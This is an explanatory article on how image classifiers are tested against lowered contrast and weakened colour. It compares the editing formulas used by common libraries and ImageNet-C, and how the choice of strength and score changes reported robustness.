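# How image classifiers respond to low contrast and weak colour: applying the changes, measuring the effect and judging reports of robustness

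## Contrast, saturation and what it means for a classifier to tolerate a change

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label, such as "lemon", "school bus" or "Persian cat", from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the image in successive layers. Developers mostly train and test classifiers on clear colour pictures. In use, classifiers are also given photographs taken in fog, at dusk, with cheap cameras or on black-and-white film, conditions that weaken the differences between light and dark or remove the colour. To measure the effect, researchers alter ordinary test photographs on a computer and count how many the classifier still labels correctly.

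### How a computer stores a photograph

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each pixel holds three such numbers, for red, green and blue (lecture slides, University of Texas at Arlington). The values for each colour form a channel, so a colour image is a stack of three grids of equal size. Ranjay Krishna (2026), in a lecture at the University of Washington, gives the example of a picture of 800 by 600 pixels, which has 1.44 million numbers across its three channels.

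Colour can be described with coordinates other than red, green and blue. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also used HSV, whose channels are hue, saturation and value (a measure of intensity), and CIELAB, which has one channel for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Both let a tester change the colour channels without changing the intensity channel.

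### What a CNN takes in and puts out

A CNN usually receives a reduced version of the photograph. In *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) followed a common routine. They resized each image, cut out the central square (224 pixels a side for most of their networks) and applied the preprocessing used in each network's original training. Preprocessing is typically a fixed rescaling of the pixel values, the same for every image, so it does not restore contrast to a washed-out picture.

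Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the network then processes the image. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs **x** by weights **w**, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies a nonlinear function φ to the sum, giving φ(**w**·**x** + *b*). In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one set of weights and each applies it to a different small patch of the image, which has the same effect as sliding a single filter over the whole image. Pooling stages between the layers keep only the strongest response in each small window, often two or three pixels across.

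The last stage, the softmax, turns the network's final responses into one number per label. These numbers add up to one and serve as probabilities. The label with the highest number is the top prediction, and that number is the network's confidence in it.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the known labels of a very large number of images and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The networks that Dodge and Karam tested had between 7 million and 138 million weights and other adjustable values. In a plain test of contrast or colour, these values stay fixed and only the images change.

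### ImageNet and clean accuracy

Most results in this field are based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Researchers mainly use a 1,000-category subset from a recognition contest that began in 2010. It has about 1.3 million training images and fifty validation images per category, 50,000 in total. Most studies test on some or all of the validation images. A CNN called AlexNet won the contest convincingly in 2012. By the following year most entries were CNNs (Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, 2023, *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*).

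Clean accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images for which the top prediction is correct. It is the usual benchmark score. Some papers add top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five most probable, because a photograph may show several objects while its label names only one. A classifier's top-5 accuracy is always at least as high as its top-1 accuracy, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each one used.

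Clean accuracy rose quickly after 2012. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists 56.5% for AlexNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50, a mid-2010s CNN that appears in nearly every study of contrast and colour. By 2021 the best network in De and Pedersen's comparison reached 86.8%, on a version of the validation set that left out pictures without colour. ImageNet accuracy is still a standard measure. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used it to choose 40 classifiers, ranging from weak to strong, from a public results table with 1,556 rows.

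A clean score describes performance on images like those in the test set. Researchers call a difference between the training images and the images in use a distribution shift. Lower contrast and weaker colour are simple examples.

### Contrast, brightness, hue and saturation in one picture

A photograph shows a lemon in a blue bowl, lit from one side by a window. A pixel on the sunny side of the lemon might have the values 240 for red, 210 for green and 40 for blue, and a pixel on the shaded side might have 150, 125 and 20.

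**Contrast** is the difference between the lighter and darker parts of the picture. To lower it, a program moves every value towards a common grey. The contrast level is the fraction of the original differences that remains. At a level of 0.5, the difference in red between the lemon's sunny and shaded sides shrinks from 90 to 45, and the lemon looks flat and hazy. At a level of 0, the whole picture is the same grey.

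The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines **brightness** as how much light an area appears to give off, let through or reflect. This is a perception, and an image file stores only pixel values, so programmers work with the overall level of those values instead. Adding 15 to every value makes the picture lighter but leaves the difference between the two sides of the lemon at 90.

**Hue** is whether a colour is red, yellow, green and so on. A hue shift moves every colour the same distance round the colour wheel, so a yellow lemon might turn green and a blue bowl magenta, while the pattern of light and shade stays roughly the same.

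**Saturation** is how far a colour is from grey. As it falls, the yellow and the blue both fade, and at zero the picture is greyscale. A common conversion formula gives the sunny side of the lemon a value of about 200 in all three channels, and would turn bowl pixels of 40, 70 and 150 into about 70 in all three. The fruit still stands out clearly, but nothing in the file now shows that it is yellow. Two objects with different hues but similar lightness would merge in greyscale.

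Lowering the contrast of all three channels also weakens an image's colour. At a contrast level of 0.5, the gap between the lemon's red and blue values falls from 200 to 100. Reducing the saturation does not lower the contrast in the same way, because most of the light-and-dark pattern remains.

Brightness and contrast are the pair people most often confuse, partly because of the controls on screens. Charles Poynton calls the labels misleading in *"BRIGHTNESS" and "CONTRAST" controls*. A monitor's BRIGHTNESS control adds or subtracts an offset from the red, green and blue signals. This sets how dark black looks, so it mainly affects the picture's contrast. Poynton explains that the CONTRAST control multiplies the signals by a scale factor, which changes how much light a full white gives and so, ideally, affects only brightness.

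Changing an image's brightness can also change its contrast. Multiplying every value in the lemon picture by one half darkens it and halves every gap between values. Adding 60 instead of 15 would raise the sunny side's red value to 300, which the file cannot store, so the program cuts it to 255. The shaded side's red value rises to 210, so the gap between the two shrinks from 90 to 45. This strong brightening unintentionally lowers contrast in the lightest parts of the image. Anyone reading a robustness paper should therefore check which operation was applied and not rely on its name.

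Hendrycks and Dietterich list brightness and contrast separately among the 15 main types of change in ImageNet-C, their widely used set of altered ImageNet pictures. They link brightness to the strength of daylight, and contrast to lighting conditions and the colour of the object. Saturation appears only in a supplementary group of four changes, so a classifier can have a good average on the main benchmark without being tested directly on saturation.

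### Accuracy, stability and the worst case

"The network tolerates low contrast" can mean several things, and Hendrycks and Dietterich formally define each. Here, *f* is the classifier, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *T* is the alteration.

**Accuracy on altered images** is the probability that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*, averaged over the alterations of interest. It is clean accuracy measured again on altered images. The alterations here are corruptions, meaning the tester applies them without regard to the model under test, just as the effects of fog or a faulty sensor don't depend on the model.

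**Stability** is the probability that the label stays the same after the change, *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), whether or not the label was right. Studies can report it as prediction agreement, the share of images that keep their label. Mertens and colleagues presented a conference poster that showed a picture beside colour-shifted copies of it, with the differing labels AlexNet gave them.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many labels change. In an invented example, a network labels 76 of 100 images correctly. After a loss of colour, 6 correct labels become wrong, 4 wrong labels become correct, and 8 change from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls only from 76% to 74%, but 18 labels have changed, so prediction agreement is 82%. In real tests, the changes are not evenly spread. When Mertens and colleagues shifted hue and saturation, predictions that were correct on the original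 image tended to change less often than those that were wrong.

The two measures can also rank networks differently. In their 2019 experiments, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding batch normalisation (layers that rescale the signals inside the network) to the CNN VGG-19 improved its accuracy on corrupted images but made its predictions less stable under slight, gradual changes. They concluded that corruption robustness and stability "track distinct concepts".

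In **the worst case**, an adversary who knows the network looks for the most harmful change within a small size limit *b*. Formally, this is the lowest probability that *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* over all added patterns δ whose size is below *b*. People often cannot see such a pattern. Dodge and Karam thought networks were unlikely to meet such carefully chosen noise in practice, so they studied everyday distortions. Their judgement suits a wildlife camera better than a content filter that people are trying to get past.

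A classifier's results on reduced contrast are a poor guide to its results on worst-case changes. Halving the contrast of the lemon picture moves the sunny red value by 56 steps, while an adversary in such tests can typically move each pixel by only a few. But halving the contrast changes all pixels by one simple rule, whereas the adversary's pattern is fitted to the weaknesses of one network.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered, could strongly reduce accuracy under common corruptions, especially fog and contrast. Two earlier studies had reported gains from adversarial methods, but they used data sets of much smaller images, so the size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the setting.

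### Why published results disagree

Dodge and Karam described the four CNNs they tested in 2016 as resilient to reduced contrast, but three years later Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner reported an "evident deterioration" at low contrast in all thirteen of theirs. Reports on colour also disagree. Mertens and colleagues measured an average loss of only 4.0% from saturation changes, whereas De and Pedersen found that removing saturation completely reduced accuracy in every network.

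Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the change, the training recipe and the choice of score. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's own networks all kept their accuracy at a contrast level of 0.75 and were all at chance at 0.01, so a tester could have judged them tolerant or intolerant depending on the lowest contrast tested. A short round of extra training on pictures of varied contrast removed most of the accuracy loss in the five networks that received it.

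The same result can sound better or worse depending on the score used to report it. In De and Pedersen's test, removing colour cut a ResNet's accuracy from 78.3% to 67.4%, which could be reported as a loss of about eleven points or as keeping 86% of the original accuracy. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used the relative score and found that a ResNet50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images, though on an easier task with 16 broad categories. They also found that networks trained on medical images mostly depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, so tolerance of colour loss on ImageNet may not carry over to pictures of skin or blood cells.

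## Applying a contrast or saturation change to a finished image

Most published tests change the pixel values of a finished photograph (post-processing), which takes only a few lines of code. But papers and software libraries use different formulas under the same name, and the choice of formula can change a pixel's value by almost 100 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The stage at which the tester makes the change also affects the result.

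### The order of the steps

A classifier comes with a preprocessing routine, and the edit belongs in the middle of it:

1. Resize the photograph and cut out the central square, at the size the network takes.
2. Change the contrast or the saturation.
3. Clip any value below 0 or above 255 to that limit, then round to whole numbers, as an ordinary image file with 8 bits per channel requires.
4. Apply the model's own fixed rescaling (normalisation).

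Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner edited images after resizing and cropping them, and before normalising them. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a PyPI package for making ImageNet-C pictures, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 255, so its edit also comes after the crop and before normalisation.

Swapping steps 1 and 2 makes little difference to a contrast test with a fixed grey as the target, because resizing averages neighbouring pixels and the edit treats every pixel alike. The order matters when the edit uses the picture's own mean. For example, a photograph of a dark bird in front of a bright sky might average 160 overall but 100 in the central square. At a contrast level of 0.1, every new value includes nine tenths of the mean, so editing before cropping leaves the square 54 levels lighter than editing afterwards.

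Editing after normalisation does more damage. Many ImageNet models subtract the training set's average colour and divide by the standard deviation in each channel. For the red channel the usual figures are 0.485 and 0.229, on a scale where white is 1, so a red value of 100 out of 255 becomes about −0.41 and a value of 240 becomes about 1.99. A formula that blends towards 0.5 then no longer blends towards mid-grey. Some library functions also clip values to the range 0 to 1, which would set all the darker areas in a picture of average brightness to exactly zero.

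The standard ImageNet-C files are already cropped to 224 pixels. A common routine enlarges each picture to 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224. If a tester runs it on these files, the network receives only about 77% of the picture's area. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the altered pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their contrast test includes a little compression. Running the code directly, without saving the pictures, avoids that compression.

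### Contrast as a blend

The usual way to change contrast is to mix each pixel value with a constant *m*:

new = *c* × old + (1 − *c*) × *m*

Paul Haeberli and Douglas Voorhies described a general method for changing contrast, colour and other image qualities in a 1994 magazine article, *Image Processing by Linear Interpolation and Extrapolation*. They mixed an image with a second image that lacks the quality to be changed. A weight between 0 and 1 on the original image reduces the quality (interpolation), and a weight above 1 strengthens it (extrapolation). Pillow is the most widely used image library for Python. Its *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance* refers to the article and mixes the picture with uniform grey to change contrast, a greyscale copy to change colour, black to change brightness and a blurred copy to change sharpness.

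When *c* is between 0 and 1, the result always stays in range and needs no clipping. Raising contrast can push values out of range, and clipping them removes detail in the darkest and brightest areas. With *c* = 2 and mid-grey as *m*, for example, all values below 64 turn black and all values above 191 turn white.

The formula leaves *m* open. In a dark, warm-toned picture, suppose that the average colour is (60, 40, 20), written as red, green and blue. Its greyscale copy then has a mean of about 44. At *c* = 0.25, a pixel of (100, 60, 20) can become any of these:

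| Blend with | *m* | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mid-grey | 127.5 | (121, 111, 101) |
| Mean of the greyscale copy | 44 | (58, 48, 38) |
| Average colour | (60, 40, 20) | (70, 45, 20) |
| Black | 0 | (25, 15, 5) |

In every row, differences between pixels within one channel shrink to a quarter. Overall brightness and tint vary widely, and both change the input to the network's first layer.

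Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner reduced contrast by blending images with mid-grey, although they presented their method as an alternative to blending with grey. They scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied each value by *c* and added (1 − *c*)/2. The added term equals (1 − *c*) × 0.5, and 0.5 is mid-grey on this scale. They described the result as a change in Michelson contrast, a measure from vision science that divides the difference between the lightest and darkest values by their sum.

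If a picture runs from pure black to pure white, blending it with mid-grey at contrast level *c* gives a Michelson contrast of *c*. The contrast falls further in a darker picture. If the values run from 0 to 0.4, a contrast level of 0.5 moves them to between 0.25 and 0.45, and the Michelson contrast drops from 1 to 0.29. Blending the same picture with its own mean, say 0.2, gives values from 0.1 to 0.3 and a Michelson contrast of 0.5. Mid-grey thus reduces contrast more than the mean does in night scenes, at least by this measure.

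Pillow adjusts contrast by blending the image with a uniform grey, which it calculates by averaging a greyscale copy of the image and rounding to a whole number. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training networks, does nearly the same in *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* but doesn't round the average. PyTorch's documentation page *adjust_contrast* describes the result at a factor of 0 only as "a solid gray image", so a tester has to read the code to find out which grey.

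ImageNet-C uses a different mean. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, averages the red, green and blue channels separately, so the target *m* is the picture's average colour. A photograph of a frog on a leaf stays greenish even at very low contrast, whereas the grey targets remove the green along with the contrast. Networks may classify pictures more accurately under ImageNet-C's version when the overall tint is a clue to the label.

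Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, has a contrast function that multiplies every value by the factor. This is a blend with black (*m* = 0), so lowering the contrast also darkens the picture, and a factor of 0 gives a black image. The developers took the convention from a textbook by Richard Szeliski and warn that other libraries may give different results. In Pillow, the same operation is called "Brightness".

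Kornia also has a second function for users who want Pillow's behaviour. According to its description, a factor of 0 gives a black image, but the code actually returns the mean grey. For greyscale pictures, this function computes a single mean over the whole batch, so the result for one picture depends on the others in the batch.

Papers often omit the target of the blend. Dodge and Karam blended their test pictures with "a gray image", citing Haeberli and Voorhies, but did not specify which grey. Anyone repeating their experiment has to guess, and the choice makes a difference for very dark or very light photographs.

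The software version can matter too. Daniels (2009), in *ImageEnhance.Contrast*, reported that a user had found a fault in the contrast function of PIL, Pillow's predecessor. The developer, Fredrik Lundh, corrected the calculation of the mean and said nobody had changed the code since 1996. The fix came before CNNs became the dominant method for image classification, so the fault probably affects none of the results discussed here.

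### How rounding removes detail

At very low contrast, rounding to whole numbers removes much of the picture's detail. Blending with mid-grey at *c* = 0.05 moves black (0) to 121.1 and white (255) to 133.9, so rounding leaves only 14 of the original 256 levels, from 121 to 134. At *c* = 0.01 the range runs from 126.2 to 128.8, and four levels remain. The number of levels is about 255 × *c* + 1.

In the picture of the lemon, the red values of 240 on the sunny side and 150 on the shaded side become 133 and 129 at *c* = 0.05. The lemon still has a light side and a dark side, but the texture of the peel is less well preserved, because each remaining level covers about 20 of the old ones. Two neighbouring pixels that differed by 10 have an even chance of becoming identical. At *c* = 0.01, the two sides of the lemon differ by a single level.

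Whether an edit rounds pixel values depends on how the image is stored at the time. PyTorch drops the fractions in 8-bit images instead of rounding to the nearest whole number, which leaves 13 and 3 levels in the two examples if the picture's mean is mid-grey. It keeps the fractions in images stored as decimal numbers, and Kornia works with decimals throughout. Many loading routines convert a picture to decimals just before normalisation, so a tester who applies the edit after that conversion skips the rounding, perhaps without noticing.

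Rounding changes what the test measures. An unrounded picture at *c* = 0.01 looks blank to a person but still contains all the original information, so multiplying the differences between pixels by 100 would restore the photograph. Rounding discards some of that information, and the original can no longer be recovered. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner give their formula without a rounding step. If they rounded to 8 bits, the networks that fell to chance at the lowest contrast level were given images with only four levels per channel.

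Saving the changed picture as a JPEG can remove more detail. JPEG compression stores each small block of the picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Low contrast makes the patterns weaker, so more of the fine ones round to zero. Testers who want to study contrast alone can avoid this by saving their pictures in a lossless format such as PNG, or by not saving them at all.

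Rounding errors also build up when a tester makes a series of pictures by editing each one to produce the next. Repeatedly multiplying pixel values by 0.9 should fade a picture to black, but a stored value of 4 becomes 3.6, which rounds back to 4, so that pixel never gets darker. Applying each strength of the change directly to the original avoids this build-up.

### Two ways to weaken colour

Software reduces saturation in two common ways. One blends the picture with its greyscale copy, and the other scales the saturation channel in HSV.

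The greyscale blend has the same form as the contrast formula:

new = *g* × old + (1 − *g*) × *Y*

Here *g* is the colour gain and *Y* is the pixel's own grey. PyTorch computes the grey as 0.2989 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Green counts most because human eyes are most sensitive to it, and blue counts least. For an orange pixel of (200, 120, 40), the grey is about 135. At *g* = 0.5 the pixel becomes (167, 127, 87), and at *g* = 0 all three channels are 135. The weighted sum stays the same, so the picture loses colour but keeps its pattern of light and dark. Pillow uses this method in its "Color" control.

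A gain above 1 makes colours more vivid and may push channel values outside the 0–255 range. At *g* = 2 the orange pixel would become (265, 105, −55), which the program has to clip to (255, 105, 0).

In HSV, the value *V* is simply the largest of the three channels, and the saturation *S* is (largest − smallest) / largest. The orange pixel has *V* = 200 and *S* = 160/200 = 0.8. To weaken the colour, a program multiplies *S* by a factor *k*, leaves hue and value alone, and converts back. Since the distance of each channel below the largest one is proportional to *S*, the whole procedure comes down to another blend:

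new = *k* × old + (1 − *k*) × *V*

The target is now the pixel's largest channel. At *k* = 0.5 the orange pixel becomes (200, 160, 120), and at *k* = 0 it becomes (200, 200, 200), far lighter than the 135 of the greyscale blend. HSV desaturation therefore brightens every coloured pixel, and the strongest colours change most:

| Original colour | Greyscale blend, *g* = 0 | HSV, *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
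| Orange (200, 120, 40) | 135 | 200 |
| Pure red (255, 0, 0) | 76 | 255 |
| Pure blue (0, 0, 255) | 29 | 255 |
| Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) | 226 | 255 |
| White (255, 255, 255) | 255 | 255 |

Removing all saturation in HSV turns a pure red sign with white lettering entirely white, so the letters disappear. The greyscale blend keeps them readable, as white on dark grey, but it turns some other pairs of colours into the same grey. For example, red at (200, 0, 0) and green at (0, 102, 0) both become 60, while HSV gives them greys of 200 and 102.

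A fall in accuracy after HSV desaturation can come from lost colour, extra brightness or lost edges. The greyscale blend is better for testing the effect of colour because it changes fewer other things. Removing the two colour channels in CIELAB also avoids most of the brightening, because CIELAB's lightness channel is designed to follow human perception.

HSV is still common. Kornia's main saturation function uses it, though the library also has a version based on greyscale for compatibility with Pillow. In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Swingler faded pictures towards grey in 30 steps, multiplying *S* by 0.9 at each one. After the last step, about 4% of the saturation is left and the orange pixel becomes roughly (200, 197, 193), which looks light grey.

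The order of resizing and changing the saturation matters more in HSV than with the greyscale blend. If a pure red pixel lies next to a pure blue one, shrinking the picture first averages them to a purple of about (128, 0, 128), and removing the saturation in HSV then gives mid-grey. Removing the saturation first turns both pixels white, and they stay white after shrinking. The greyscale blend gives the same dark grey in either order, apart from rounding. Swingler resized the pictures before editing them.

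### Names that mislead

A chart with "saturation" in its title may cover stronger colour as well as weaker colour. ImageNet-C's supplementary change "saturate" has five severities, and only the first two reduce the colour. In YAMLE's copy of the code, those two multiply *S* by 0.3 and 0.1. The other three multiply it by 2, 5 and 20 for pictures of the usual size, and the last two also add a fixed amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich included the change because people often make colours stronger or weaker when editing photographs.

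At the highest severity, even a nearly grey wall becomes vivid. A grey pixel with a value of 150 turns pinkish, about (150, 120, 120), because the code gives grey the same hue number as red and then adds saturation. An average over all five severities mostly measures how well a network performs on oversaturated images. The separate scores for severities 1 and 2 measure the effect of weak colour, though neither severity removes colour completely.

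The same severity number can also mean different strengths at different image sizes. In YAMLE's version, at least, severity 1 of the contrast change keeps 0.4 of the original differences between pixel values in full-size pictures, but 0.75 in pictures of 32 pixels or less.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used "saturation" for something else again. They scaled each pixel value *v* to between 0 and 1 and replaced it with

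sign(2*v* − 1) × |2*v* − 1|^(2/*p*) / 2 + 1/2

where *p* is their saturation level. At *p* = 2 nothing changes. Higher levels push every value towards black or white, and lower levels push values towards mid-grey. This is a change of contrast, and an uneven one. At *p* = 1, a value of 0.75 moves to 0.625, just as it would in a mid-grey blend at *c* = 0.5. But a value of 0.95 moves only to 0.905, whereas the blend would take it to 0.725. The purpose was to wipe out texture while keeping outlines, so their results belong with other studies of texture and shape. They are no evidence about greyscale pictures.

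In photography, "saturation" can also mean that a sensor has reached its limit. Swingler used the word this way for pictures that fade to white, as in very bright light. Elsewhere, Swingler grouped fades to black, white and grey as "color saturation based" changes.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) defines its contrast change as multiplying the intensities by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Taken literally, this is a blend with black, so it also darkens or lightens the whole picture. About half of the test pictures get more contrast rather than less.

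The written formula may not describe the edit that was actually made. Zimmerli and colleagues described their brightness change as adding a number between 0.3 and 1.7 to each intensity. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would turn many pictures almost entirely white, and on a scale from 0 to 255, nobody would notice it. Their brightness and contrast ranges match what PyTorch's standard tool for random colour changes produces from settings of 0.7 and 0.9. That tool multiplies for brightness and blends with the mean grey for contrast. If the team used this tool, which their code would show, the edit was an ordinary contrast change and only the written formula is wrong.

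Running the code on a small test picture with the factor set to 0 shows which convention it follows. For contrast, a black result means plain multiplication, a tinted result means separate channel means, and a grey that changes from picture to picture means the code uses the picture's mean brightness. For saturation, a single pure red pixel comes out at about 76 if the code blends with a greyscale copy and at 255 if it works in HSV.

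### What the edit leaves out

A digital edit reproduces only part of what happens when a camera takes a picture in poor conditions.

**Noise in dim light.** Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. A spot on the sensor that collects 10,000 photons on average typically varies by about 100, or 1%. With only 100 photons the variation is about 10, or 10%, so real pictures of dim scenes are grainy. Lowering the contrast on a computer, however, shrinks the noise along with everything else. If the two sides of an object differ by 90 levels and the noise is 3 levels, then at *c* = 0.1 the difference is 9 and the noise is 0.3, which mostly disappears in rounding. Hendrycks and Dietterich link one of their noise corruptions to low light, but ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, so none of its pictures has both low contrast and added noise. Since CNNs handle noise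 badly, a good score on pictures with edited contrast may overstate how well they handle dim scenes.

The standard physical model of haze is also a blend, with the colour of the air as *m*, but the share of the original image that remains falls with distance. If an object keeps 80% of its contrast at 50 metres, it keeps about 41% at 200 metres and 11% at 500 metres. A nearby car therefore stays clear while the hills behind it fade. A uniform contrast change affects the car and the hills equally, so it can weaken contrast more than real haze does on a close object and less on a distant one.

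ImageNet-C's fog is also independent of distance. The code in YAMLE adds a random cloud pattern to the picture and scales the sum back down. For a picture that contains pure white, this scaling alone reduces contrast to 0.4 times the original at severity 1 and 0.25 times at severity 5, so the fog test is partly a test of low contrast.

**Light and shadow within a scene.** Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner point out that contrast also varies within real scenes, because objects cast shadows and reflect light onto each other. A dog half in the shade has strong contrast on one side and weak contrast on the other, which a single value of *c* for the whole picture cannot produce.

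A camera processes a photograph before saving it, so the finished image is not a direct record of the light. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) describes how the camera's processor first corrects for the colour of the lighting (white balance) and then adjusts hue, saturation and tone, often in a style the user has chosen. Even without these adjustments, pixel values are not proportional to brightness. In sRGB, the usual encoding for pictures on screens, halving the light lowers a pixel value of 200 to about 146, while halving the pixel value gives 100. Most cameras would also respond to a darker scene with a longer exposure or more amplification, so the picture might be noisier or more blurred but no darker.

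Greyscale conversion has a similar limit. Early black-and-white film hardly reacted to red light, so red objects came out nearly black, darker than they would in a conversion using the standard weights. Infrared cameras at night record leaves as bright, and dark print on dark cloth can be invisible or clear in their images, depending on the dye. A network that performs well on converted colour photographs has been tested on only one kind of colourless image.

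White balance shows how much a camera's processing can matter. When a camera misjudges the lighting, the whole picture takes on a blue or orange cast. Afifi and Brown found that ordinary colour edits imitate this poorly and often produce colours that rarely occur in reality, such as green skin or purple grass. They built a more realistic method from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten more versions covering five white-balance settings in two processing styles. For a new picture, the method finds photographs with similar colours and applies a weighted mixture of their colour changes. On ImageNet validation pictures altered this way, six CNNs from 2012 to 2015 lost 10 to 11 percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

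## Choosing the strengths, the test images and the score

After settling on an editing formula, a tester must choose how strongly to apply it, which images to use and what score to report. Each choice can determine whether a network passes.

### How far down the test goes

Take an invented network that labels 80% of unaltered photographs correctly. As contrast falls, its accuracy drops slowly at first and then steeply:

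| Contrast kept | Accuracy | Drop | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | – | 100% |
| 50% | 78% | 2 points | 97.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 10 points | 87.5% |
| 15% | 45% | 35 points | 56% |
| 5% | 10% | 70 points | 12.5% |

A tester who stops at 30% contrast finds a mean drop of 6 points and will probably call the network robust, but the mean drop across all four levels is 29 points. The mean also depends on how the levels are spaced. Joining the points into a curve and averaging from 100% down to 5% contrast gives a drop of about 11 points if every percentage point of contrast counts equally, and about 26 if every halving counts equally.

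Published tests also differ in the strengths they use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested contrast levels from 0.3 to 0.7, a range they considered realistic for photo editing, and found losses of about one point or less on ImageNet. Most of that range is milder than the mildest contrast level in ImageNet-C (0.4). *SwordBench* (2026) used ImageNet-C but left out the strongest of its five levels because the damage often hid the object. That is a sensible reason, but readers can't compare the resulting average with one that covers all five levels.

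Some testers set the strengths by looking at the networks' results. Swingler tuned most edits to bring accuracy close to zero after 30 steps, which shows the whole decline but makes different edits look about equally harmful by design. The 2026 study *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* avoided this by fixing its strengths before testing any model. It compared 500 images per data set with their altered copies, using standard measures of image similarity, and made the strongest level harsh but not so harsh that models would only guess. Even so, at the same level, one type of damage was often harder for the models than another.

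A preset list of strengths can also leave gaps. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, estimated how much visual information each altered picture had lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They divided the scale into 40 equal bins and checked nine ImageNet-C corruptions, though not contrast. The five preset strengths covered only 33% to 59% of the scale. For one kind of noise, the presets missed almost all of the milder half. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had nearly the same ImageNet-C accuracy under this noise, but one did better than the other when the team sampled the full range.

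Severity levels can't replace measured strengths. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues compared two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" and found that their levels 1 to 5 did not match. They suggest keeping each program's levels but also reporting how much the altered images differ from the originals.

A large visible change does not necessarily make a picture hard to classify. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On MMBench, a general set of questions, strong darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1.

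### Drops, ratios and curves

The **absolute drop** is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, in percentage points. The **relative drop** is that difference divided by clean accuracy. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer scientific questions about images, uses the relative drop, written as 1 − (altered accuracy / clean accuracy). *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists its complement, the retention rate, which is altered accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

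The absolute and relative drops can rank two networks differently. Suppose the invented network above is network A, and an invented network B starts from a lower clean accuracy:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy at 50, 30, 15 and 5% contrast | 78, 70, 45, 10% | 58, 50, 30, 8% |
| Mean accuracy on altered images | 50.8% | 36.5% |
| Mean absolute drop | 29.3 points | 23.5 points |
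| Mean relative drop | 36.6% | 39.2% |

B has the smaller absolute drop, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. A has the smaller relative drop and labels more pictures correctly at every level, so it is the better choice of the two for hazy photographs.

A **curve normalised to clean accuracy** plots the retention rate at each strength, so every network starts at 100%. This makes it easy to compare where the declines begin, but the curves no longer show which network is more accurate. At 5% contrast, B keeps 13.3% of its clean accuracy and A keeps 12.5%, so B's curve is higher even though A gets more pictures right.

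None of these scores corrects for lucky guesses. With 1,000 equally common labels, guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, but with 16 it gives 6.25%. Saxena and colleagues measured this baseline by asking the questions without the pictures. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and about 42% without it. Its retention rate would therefore be about 47% even if the pictures were too damaged to be of any use. To correct for this, Saxena and colleagues divided each drop in accuracy by the gap between the two scores, so 100% means the model gets no benefit from the picture.

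They also reported the worst result, because an average can hide a few severe failures. Across 133 kinds and strengths of damage, the same model lost about 2.5 points on average but 30.2 points in the worst case.

### Corruption error

To calculate a network's corruption error on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five strengths of one corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. A score of 71 means the network makes 71% as many errors as AlexNet. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average across all 15.

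Corruption error cannot show which corruption is harder for a network, because each score is divided by AlexNet's error on that corruption. ResNet-50 scores 71 on contrast and 77 on JPEG compression, even though contrast was much harder for it. AlexNet's average error was 85.3% on contrast and 60.7% on JPEG. Multiplying these figures by ResNet-50's scores, taken as percentages, gives ResNet-50's own average error, about 61% on contrast and 47% on JPEG.

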